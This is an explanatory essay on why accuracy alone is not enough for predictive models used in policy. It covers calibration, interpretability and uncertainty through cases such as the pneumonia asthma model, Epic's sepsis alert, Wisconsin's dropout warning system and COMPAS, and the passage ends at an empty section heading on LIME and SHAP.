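# Why accuracy is not enough when predictive models guide policy: interpretability and uncertainty in high-stakes forecasting

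## What do accuracy, interpretability and uncertainty mean for a predictive model?

A predictive model uses known facts about a person, a place or an economy to estimate something nobody knows yet. Courts, schools, benefit offices, weather services and central banks use such models. Many of the decisions that follow are high-stakes, meaning that errors can seriously harm people's liberty, health, safety or livelihood. Developers usually judge a model by how closely its predictions match what later happened. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that for such decisions people should also be able to understand how the model works. Some people who make forecasts for officials also ask for an honest statement of how uncertain each forecast is.

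Public bodies use predictive models mainly to score individuals and to forecast events. A judge setting bail wants to know how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, a school district wants to know which pupils may drop out, and a benefits agency wants to know which claims to check. The same model scores thousands of people, and each of them has reason to ask how it produced their score. Event forecasts cover a wide range of subjects. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the whole field, includes weather, floods, inflation and the risk of violence and wars. A single forecast of such an event may serve a whole country. It may be a point forecast, which gives one value ("inflation will be 3%") or a yes or no, or a probabilistic forecast, which gives probabilities for the possible outcomes.

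### Fitting a model and testing it

Both uses start from past cases. Each case pairs some inputs, such as a pupil's age and attendance, with the outcome. The analyst chooses a family of possible models (all straight-line formulas, say, or all decision trees up to a certain size) and a way to measure error. A computer then searches the family for the member with the smallest average error on the past cases. In symbols, with N cases, inputs x and outcomes y, it looks for the model h that minimises

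(1/N) × Σ error(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that the model that best fits the available data is normally not the one in its family that would do best on new cases. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its data as well as real ones, so analysts hold some cases back and test the model on those. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 inputs each, to predict which patients would die. They fitted their models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

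Held-out cases from the same hospitals resemble the cases used to build the model. A harder test uses people from another place, period or setting, who may differ from the people whose data the model was built on. This difference, called distribution shift, can make predictions less accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through one such test of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX was built on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and tested on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

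### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right, though people also use the word loosely for any score of how closely predictions match outcomes. If a model outputs probabilities, measuring its accuracy in the strict sense requires a cut-off that turns them into yes-or-no predictions. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For a model that predicts school dropout, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pupil who dropped out received a higher predicted probability of dropping out than a randomly chosen pupil who stayed, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks perfectly. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities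 match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time.

The table applies all three to ten invented pupils and three invented models.

| | Dropped out | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pupils with good attendance | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Five pupils with poor attendance | 4 of 5 | 80% | 99% | 8% |
| Accuracy (cut-off at 50%) | | 80% | 80% | 50% |
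| AUC | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Calibration | | good | too extreme | too low |

All three models rank the pupils identically, so they have the same AUC. Only model A's probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Model B is also as accurate as model A, but a head teacher who believed its 1% prediction would be wrong about one pupil in five.

Real models can also rank patients well while giving inaccurate probabilities. ADNEX kept an AUC of 0.91 on the later patients, but 23% more of them had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two heart-disease models on two million British patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual 20% cut-off, it would have marked 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared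 with 110 for the other model, which was well calibrated.

When an event is rare, a forecaster can achieve high accuracy without looking at any evidence, simply by always predicting that it won't happen. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs an example from 1884. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results for 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Tornadoes had occurred in only 51 of those cases, and within two months G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley's forecasts were still more useful, because they caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have caught none.

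An uninformative forecast can also be well calibrated. Someone who forecasts a 2% chance every day for an event that happens on 2% of days is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is one built in a restricted form so that people can follow how it reaches each prediction. Rudin gives a rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years, fitted to data from Broward County, Florida. In plain words it runs:

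1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list, which looks like a rule of thumb, by searching for the list with the smallest sum of its error rate on past cases and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

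A generalised additive model, or GAM, allows more detail. It adds up one curve per input:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f is a curve that the computer fits to one input, and g is a fixed conversion between the total and the probability scale. Linear models are the special case in which every curve is a straight line, and simple points scores belong to the same family. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and rises to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. With the logistic conversion usual for yes-or-no outcomes, that gap of 0.60 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8, whatever the patient's other inputs. Their full version also has terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can inspect as heat maps, though with more effort. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) notes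 that a GAM's graphs describe exactly how the model computes a prediction.

A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is separate from the model it explains. The developer first builds a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, and then uses another method to explain its predictions. One such method takes a single case, runs the black box on similar cases, and fits a small linear formula to the results. The formula approximates the black box near that case, but it may rely on different inputs. This mismatch is one of Rudin's main reasons for preferring models that need no separate explanation.

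A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow, as large neural networks tend to be, or because its owner keeps it secret. Often both are true, but not always. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin judges from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company published it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a way for a lender to give each refused applicant a true reason while hiding the full model from competitors. If the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, the lender might tell a 19-year-old that it refuses people with such an income who are 20 or younger. This is true, but it hides the fact that the model also refuses older people with such an income.

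### Why interpretability has no single definition

Defining interpretability as "people can follow it" doesn't specify which people, or what following involves. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed how researchers used the word and found that they meant several different things by it. He argues that people who ask for an interpretation as well as a test score must care about something the score misses, since the score needs only predictions and outcomes. For example, an employer may want a hiring model to be ethical and legal as well as good at picking productive staff, but nobody has a formula for ethics or legality. Other people want to find causes, to judge whether a model will work in new conditions, to check it for racial bias, or to give a human decision maker more useful information than a number alone. A model that serves one of these purposes may do little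 for the others.

Lipton then separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which offers other useful information about its predictions. Transparency itself comes at three levels:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. The four-line rule list passes easily.
- Decomposability: each input, number and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, too many to hold in mind at once, yet a doctor can read each graph separately.
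- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the fitting procedure, and can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single answer. This is true of linear models and not of deep neural networks.

By this analysis, linear models and rule lists are not always more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to understand than an unwieldy rule list. A single weight can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People offer only post-hoc explanations of their own decisions, and Lipton warns that such explanations can be plausible but false. He asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense. Rudin is far more confident that interpretability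 is valuable, but she agrees that it has no all-purpose definition, because what counts as readable differs between fields. The interpretable models she recommends are mostly simulatable or decomposable.

### Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance

A person can fully understand how a model works and still not know how far to rely on a particular prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare asking whether a coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but before the toss only the Swahili question can be settled, by checking a dictionary. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance, while uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. In an example they borrow from weather forecasting,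 a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess because data are scarce. The percentages alone do not show which forecast is better supported.

Lack of knowledge has two sources that call for different remedies. The analyst may have too few cases to identify the best model in the chosen family, and more cases will help. Or the family itself may be wrong, as when the analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship, and more cases will not correct the error.

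The line between chance and ignorance is less firm than the coin example suggests. Pupils who look alike on attendance alone may differ clearly once the school also records illness at home, in which case what looked like chance was a missing input. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the line as a modelling decision about where to stop refining, and adds a third category, uncertainty about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities. They propose starting from the decision at hand and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action.

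That criticism is a problem for many published measures of uncertainty, but less so for the rough distinction, which still matters in practice. An official who can wait, or pay for more data, needs to know whether doing so would help, though one who must act today may not care where the uncertainty comes from.

### Two separate demands

Understanding a model is separate from knowing how uncertain its predictions are. Anyone can follow the rule list for re-arrest, but it gives no probabilities. Rudin also presents a points score that is about as easy to read and converts each total into a risk, from 11.9% for the lowest score to 95.3% for the highest. Calibration can also be improved without understanding the model. In the 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues improved ADNEX's calibration using only its output probabilities and the patients' outcomes, a method that works equally well on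 a model nobody can inspect. Sometimes, though, both goals favor the same model. Fazelpour (2024) observes in *Disciplining Deliberation* that methods for quantifying uncertainty have a firmer theoretical basis for linear and logistic models than for deep learning, so an agency that needs reliable error margins may end up with a simpler model.

The case against relying on accuracy alone therefore consists of two claims, and either could be right without the other. The first is that people responsible for a high-stakes decision should be able to follow the model behind it, because a model can score well on tests and still have faults that someone reading it would notice. Critics reply that a black box sometimes predicts much better, and that thorough testing can justify trust in a tool nobody understands. The second is that a forecast should include calibrated probabilities, because the sensible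 action often depends on how likely the outcome is. The main reply is that officials must either act or not act, and that they and the public may misread a probability or use it as a reason to delay.

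## How can an accurate model still lead to bad policy?

A test on held-out cases estimates how well a model will predict new cases drawn from the same distribution, as Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. Policy use often breaks that condition, because an agency may apply the model somewhere new or use it to change the treatment that produced the recorded outcomes. Even if the predictions stay accurate, they may not be enough for the agency to decide what to do. The best-documented failures come from hospitals and schools, where researchers could compare predictions with actual outcomes.

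### Records shaped by past treatment

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients, and Caruana and colleagues explained why when they returned to the problem in 2015.

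Another program in the project produced readable if-then rules. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

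Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the danger:

1. Asthmatic patients in the test records, like those in the records used for fitting, had usually received intensive care.
2. A model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk was therefore right about most of those in the test records, and its score improved.
3. Hospitals planned to use the model to decide who could stay at home. An asthmatic patient with a low predicted risk would then miss the care that had made the risk low.
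4. The records could not show how such patients fare at home, because hospitals had seldom left them there.

The model used a patient's record to estimate the probability of death with the usual care, but the decision depended on that patient's probability of death without hospital care. Correcting the model would, if anything, have lowered its test score, because it would have become less accurate for patients who did receive intensive care.

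The logistic regression had the same fault, but the team could remove it by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive. They could have repaired the networks too, for instance by refitting them without the asthma input, but they worried that they could not tell which other patterns needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might associate pregnancy with lower risk and recommend sending these women home.

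The GAM that Caruana and colleagues fitted in 2015 supports that worry. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody in the original project had noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

People could find this failure because the model was interpretable. Stated uncertainty would not have revealed it, because the link between asthma and survival was consistent in the records and a model could justifiably assign it high confidence. Readers recognized the fault only because they knew that asthma is dangerous, and they might have missed a similar fault that looked medically plausible. Whether the pattern counts as a fault also depends on how the model is used. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana,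 2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, who need to know what happens to patients under usual care, but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

### Signals that do not travel

A model can also score well by using a clue that exists only where its data came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

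The network scored highly partly because it could tell the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any lungs, would have produced an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where that ranking cannot help, the network's AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

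To check that the network was using the difference, the researchers built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how they divided the cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
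| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, the model's score rose on test images from familiar hospitals and fell on images from outside. The direction is clear, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

X-rays contain many traces of where they come from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Within Mount Sinai, another network could always tell whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department).

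Neither interpretability nor stated uncertainty would have been a dependable safeguard here. The pneumonia network had almost seven million parameters, far too many to read. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, highlighted the metal marker. But on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the marker would have achieved little. The test in Indiana exposed the problem, which the network's probabilities had not revealed because models fitted at one hospital were badly calibrated at the other.

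But an outside test can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may detect the tube instead of the collapse. Such a network could do well at any hospital and still miss the collapse in new patients, who have no tube yet. It would help to know which part of the image the prediction depends on.

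### Falling performance in new places

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from tests at three sites.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Only 7% of all sepsis cases were flagged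 by the model and missed by clinicians, and these are the cases where an alert is most useful.

Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Later studies elsewhere also found weak performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three of them, covering nearly 923,000 cases, and found an AUC of 0.65.

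Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

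False alarms remain common. Staff must investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find each patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers count predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the model's second version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction during a stay counts separately. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

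The first version of Epic's model was a logistic regression, a type people can often read, but Epic kept it proprietary. Wong and colleagues note that it used antibiotics as an input, which may have contributed to its poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the alert may come too late to help. An outside expert with access to the formula could have raised that concern, though only a test could show how much it mattered. The second version, an ensemble of decision trees, is harder to read but performs better. Stated uncertainty did not help, because Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 described the three sites it had tested, and Michigan's result fell far outside it.

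Checking calibration at each hospital would also have helped with choosing alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, one health system needed to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

### Knowing who is at risk and knowing whom to help

A model may predict well where officials use it and still not improve outcomes. Suppose tutoring would cut one pupil's chance of dropping out from 60% to 58%, and another's from 30% to 15%. A school that tutors the pupil at higher risk reduces risk by 2 percentage points instead of 15. To choose well, the school needs to know how much tutoring would reduce each pupil's risk, but a model fitted only to past outcomes predicts just the risk.

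Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) shows how hard it can be to get from an accurate model to good policy. Between 2012 and 2023, the state's education department used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to estimate the probability of graduating on time, and labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the scores of about 215,000 pupils and reported an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of the high-risk pupils.

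They then tested whether the labels helped anyone. The department added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's estimated probability of graduating and labelled the pupil high risk if the total was below 0.785. Pupils just below this cut-off were almost identical to those just above it, except that schools were supposed to attend to the labelled pupils first. A jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would therefore show the effect of the label. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, works much like an experiment for pupils near the cut-off.

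Among 1,888 such pupils, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Moving from the low-risk to the moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect, but they may also have helped a lot, since five points is roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

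One possible reason for the unclear result is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. The department told schools to look at high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not tell them how to act and did not systematically record what they did.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. A model that used only facts about schools and districts predicted slightly less accurately, yet it would have selected a group of pupils at least as suitable for help. The researchers assume that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring works much better for some of those pupils than for others, individual information could still be valuable. Rich and poor districts are sharply separated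 in Wisconsin, and the researchers warn against applying the result to places where they are not.

Finding out whether the labels worked takes an experiment, or a natural comparison like the one at the cut-off. Neither a readable model nor calibrated probabilities would have shown it. Calibration did matter for the order in which schools would reach pupils. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had a score of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. Schools that started with the lowest scores would have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

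### Forecasts that change what they forecast

If DEWS had worked perfectly, many pupils with a high-risk label would have graduated, and the system would have looked less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a successful warning a self-negating prophecy. A label can also harm pupils by lowering expectations of them. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, told The Markup that by listing children as high risk "you're already labeling them" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). The estimates at the cut-off suggest a benefit instead, but they are too imprecise to rule out a small harm.

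Public forecasts can have the same effect on a larger scale. In late March 2020, some models projected that COVID-19 hospitalisations in New York State could peak at several times the level they eventually reached. Two weeks later, Governor Andrew Cuomo asked how the experts' curve could have been so different from the real one. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, scientists who build models for policy answered that many projections show what will happen if nobody adapts. But people respond to new information, so publishing a projection can help prevent what it describes.

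That does not prove that the New York models were right. The same scientists mention that some early estimates of hospital demand in the United States relied on Chinese data, although doctors in the two countries may have had different standards for admitting patients. When an outcome is milder than the forecast, we cannot tell from the difference alone whether the model was wrong or the warning worked. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) suggests judging whether publishing a forecast did harm by comparing the likely outcomes with and without publication, but nobody can observe both.

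Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other signs, clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can make the alert count as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that this effect was small, but they could not rule it out.

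If a model is interpretable, officials can see which kinds of behaviour it treats as fixed and ask how the forecast would change if people reacted. This is useful even when the model forecasts an epidemic rather than scoring individuals. A margin of error helps only if the forecaster allowed for such reactions when calculating it.

### A general critique and a reply to it

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that problems like these are common to predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is one of the paper's examples. The authors reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and made seven criticisms, including the gap between prediction and intervention, distribution shift and the difficulty of contesting a decision. Because these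 flaws recur and are hard to fix technically, they conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids them. In *AI cannot predict the future*, they offer 27 questions for testing a developer's claim to have avoided these flaws.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues more broadly in his 2026 book *Algorithmic Realism* that data scientists should judge an algorithm by what it does once people use it, whereas their usual training centres on measures such as accuracy and fairness scores. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview about the book, he describes helping to build a model for the city of Memphis that predicted which properties needed investment. The city had no money to act on the predictions and too few technical staff to keep the software running. A clearer model or a better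 margin of error would not have solved either problem.

Defenders of predictive models can reply that the human decisions these models replace share many of the same faults. A judge who sets bail without a risk score still has to predict what defendants will do, and usually never learns what those kept in jail would have done if released. A doctor who has only seen asthmatic patients recover in intensive care might also underestimate the danger of asthma. Officials rarely know whom a programme helps, whether or not they use a model. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues argue that forecasting models can save organisations from just repeating past actions or following their leaders' "gut instincts".

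This is a good answer to anyone who would reject a model simply because it has faults, but a weaker reason to adopt one, since a model that shares the faults of human judgement may add cost without improving decisions. The useful comparison is between outcomes with and without the model. Perdomo and colleagues describe such a trial in 73 schools in the Midwest, about half of which were randomly assigned to introduce an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. Wang and colleagues are therefore right to ask developers for evidence, though their default is harder to defend where nobody has demanded the same evidence for the existing human process.

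A model's errors can also spread further than a person's. One doctor's mistaken belief affects that doctor's patients, while the first Epic model ran in hundreds of hospitals. But a known error in a model can be much easier to correct than a person's mistaken belief. The pneumonia team needed to change only one weight to stop the logistic regression from treating asthma as protective.

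## Why does Cynthia Rudin argue against explaining black boxes?

The pneumonia team could correct its logistic regression because people could read it. Many developers instead keep a black box and add a post-hoc explanation of its predictions. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions they should build an interpretable model from the start. Set out step by step, her argument runs:

1. People who make, check or contest a high-stakes decision need to know how the model behind it reaches its predictions.
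2. An interpretable model can usually predict about as well as a black box, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or past offences.
3. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, and it may rely on different inputs.
4. Even an explanation that matches the black box's predictions can leave out too much to show how it works.
5. People cannot easily combine an opaque score with facts that the model lacks.
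6. A complicated model with a separate explanation gives people more chances to make mistakes.
7. Organisations should therefore not use a black box for such decisions without a serious attempt at an interpretable model.

The asthma case supports the first premise, although critics reply that thorough testing can replace understanding. Rudin's argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy. If an interpretable model predicts as well as the black box, even modest defects in explanations are a reason to switch, because the only drawback is the extra work of building the new model. But if the black box predicts much better, the agency has to weigh those defects against the gain in accuracy.

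### Accuracy without a black box

Rudin disputes the belief that a more interpretable model must always be less accurate. As an example of this belief, she reproduces a chart from a 2016 announcement by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which depicts such a trade-off with no units on its axes and no data behind it. She does not claim that simple formulas work everywhere, and she accepts that deep neural networks brought large gains in recognising images, where a single pixel means little by itself.

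Her own doubts began with a project for the power company Con Edison, which wanted to know which of the tens of thousands of manholes in Manhattan were most likely to catch fire, smoke or explode. In *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan*, Rudin, Passonneau and colleagues (2010) describe a model that ranked the manholes, which the company used to help prioritise repairs. The data included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records of cables dating back to the 1890s. Rudin recalls that on a fixed version of the data, the different modelling methods varied in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly, because the team found errors in the records and false assumptions about how they were produced. In the end, the most accurate models were small ones with meaningful inputs.

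This is one project, recalled by someone who worked on it, and she gives no figure for the improvement. Some of the work relied on a tool that profiled individual manholes. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) says the tool helped remove outliers and inputs that only seemed predictive. Analysts could use such profiles with a black box too, so readable models may account for only part of the improvement.

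Rudin's best-known comparison sets COMPAS against the short rule list for re-arrest that the CORELS program found. In symbols, CORELS looks for the list d that minimises

R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK,

where ℓ(d) is the share of past cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules and λ is the penalty per rule.

Checking every possible list would take far too long. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* that the program avoids this by building lists one rule at a time and using the fact that later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.35, and λ is 0.01. If two opening rules already misclassify 34% of all cases, any list that starts with them will total at least 0.36, so the program can discard all such lists. When no lists remain to check, it has proved that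 no list made from the candidate rules has a lower total on the past cases than the best one it found.

The data came from the news organisation ProPublica. Its journalists compiled records of people in Broward County who had been arrested in 2013 or 2014 and assessed with COMPAS, and added any later arrests up to March 2016, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Angelino and colleagues split these people into ten groups, fitted rule lists to nine and tested them on the tenth, repeating this until they had used every group for testing. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of later arrest.

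| | COMPAS | CORELS rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Trade secret | Usually three or four rules |
| Information | A 137-item questionnaire, only part of which feeds the risk scores | Age, sex and prior offences |
| Result | A score from 1 to 10 | Arrest or no arrest |
| Accuracy in Broward County | 66.0% | 66.5% |

The difference is far smaller than the variation between test groups, which was about two percentage points. More complex methods, including random forests (large collections of decision trees), did not do significantly better either. That result matters more for premise 2 than the tie with COMPAS does, because COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is secret.

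The rule lists did have an advantage, since their fitting and test data came from people in the same county. Both tools were also wrong about a third of the time. Their similar accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject COMPAS's secrecy, but it does little to justify setting bail by three rules. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, say they do not recommend using the rules. Angelino and colleagues warn that models from CORELS are unsuitable for making policy, because they do not describe causes or account for the fact that some errors do more harm than others.

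A readable model can still be unfair. The rule lists wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black defendants than for White ones, much as COMPAS did. But anyone can see that the lists use only age, sex and past offences, and can argue about whether a court should use those facts. How often interpretable models match black boxes on other problems is a broader question. Rudin's main theoretical reason for expecting them to do so is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

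### Why an explanation cannot match the whole model

If an explanation agreed with a black box on every possible case, an agency could make its predictions with the explanation and would not need the black box. Rudin infers that any simpler explanation must disagree with the black box somewhere. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about the black box in one case in ten, and the reader usually cannot tell which cases those are.

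This reasoning holds for an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but a partial reason can be completely true. In the example from Zhong and colleagues, a lender tells a refused applicant one sufficient reason and hides the rest of the model. The lender can guarantee that the reason is true because it knows the model's rules, so the example does little to help anyone explain a model that nobody can read.

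An explanation can also closely match a model's predictions while using different inputs. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an explanation that predicts arrest from race might reproduce many predictions of a model that never uses race. She believes ProPublica made this kind of mistake in 2016, when its journalists fitted a regression to COMPAS scores and concluded that Black defendants received higher scores than White defendants with similar records.

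In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested an assumption behind that regression. COMPAS's documentation gave a formula in which the score falls by the same amount with each year of age. They plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. Under the formula, these points would lie on a straight line, but the score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year between 33 and 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Once they subtracted this curve, they no longer needed race to account for the scores.

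Rudin and colleagues could not prove that COMPAS ignores race. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that feed into the scores, and some of these could stand in for race or poverty. The company that makes COMPAS later replied that its published formula was an informal description for practitioners. In their 2020 reply, Rudin and colleagues, who could not see the actual formula, point out that the published one was an equation.

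### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

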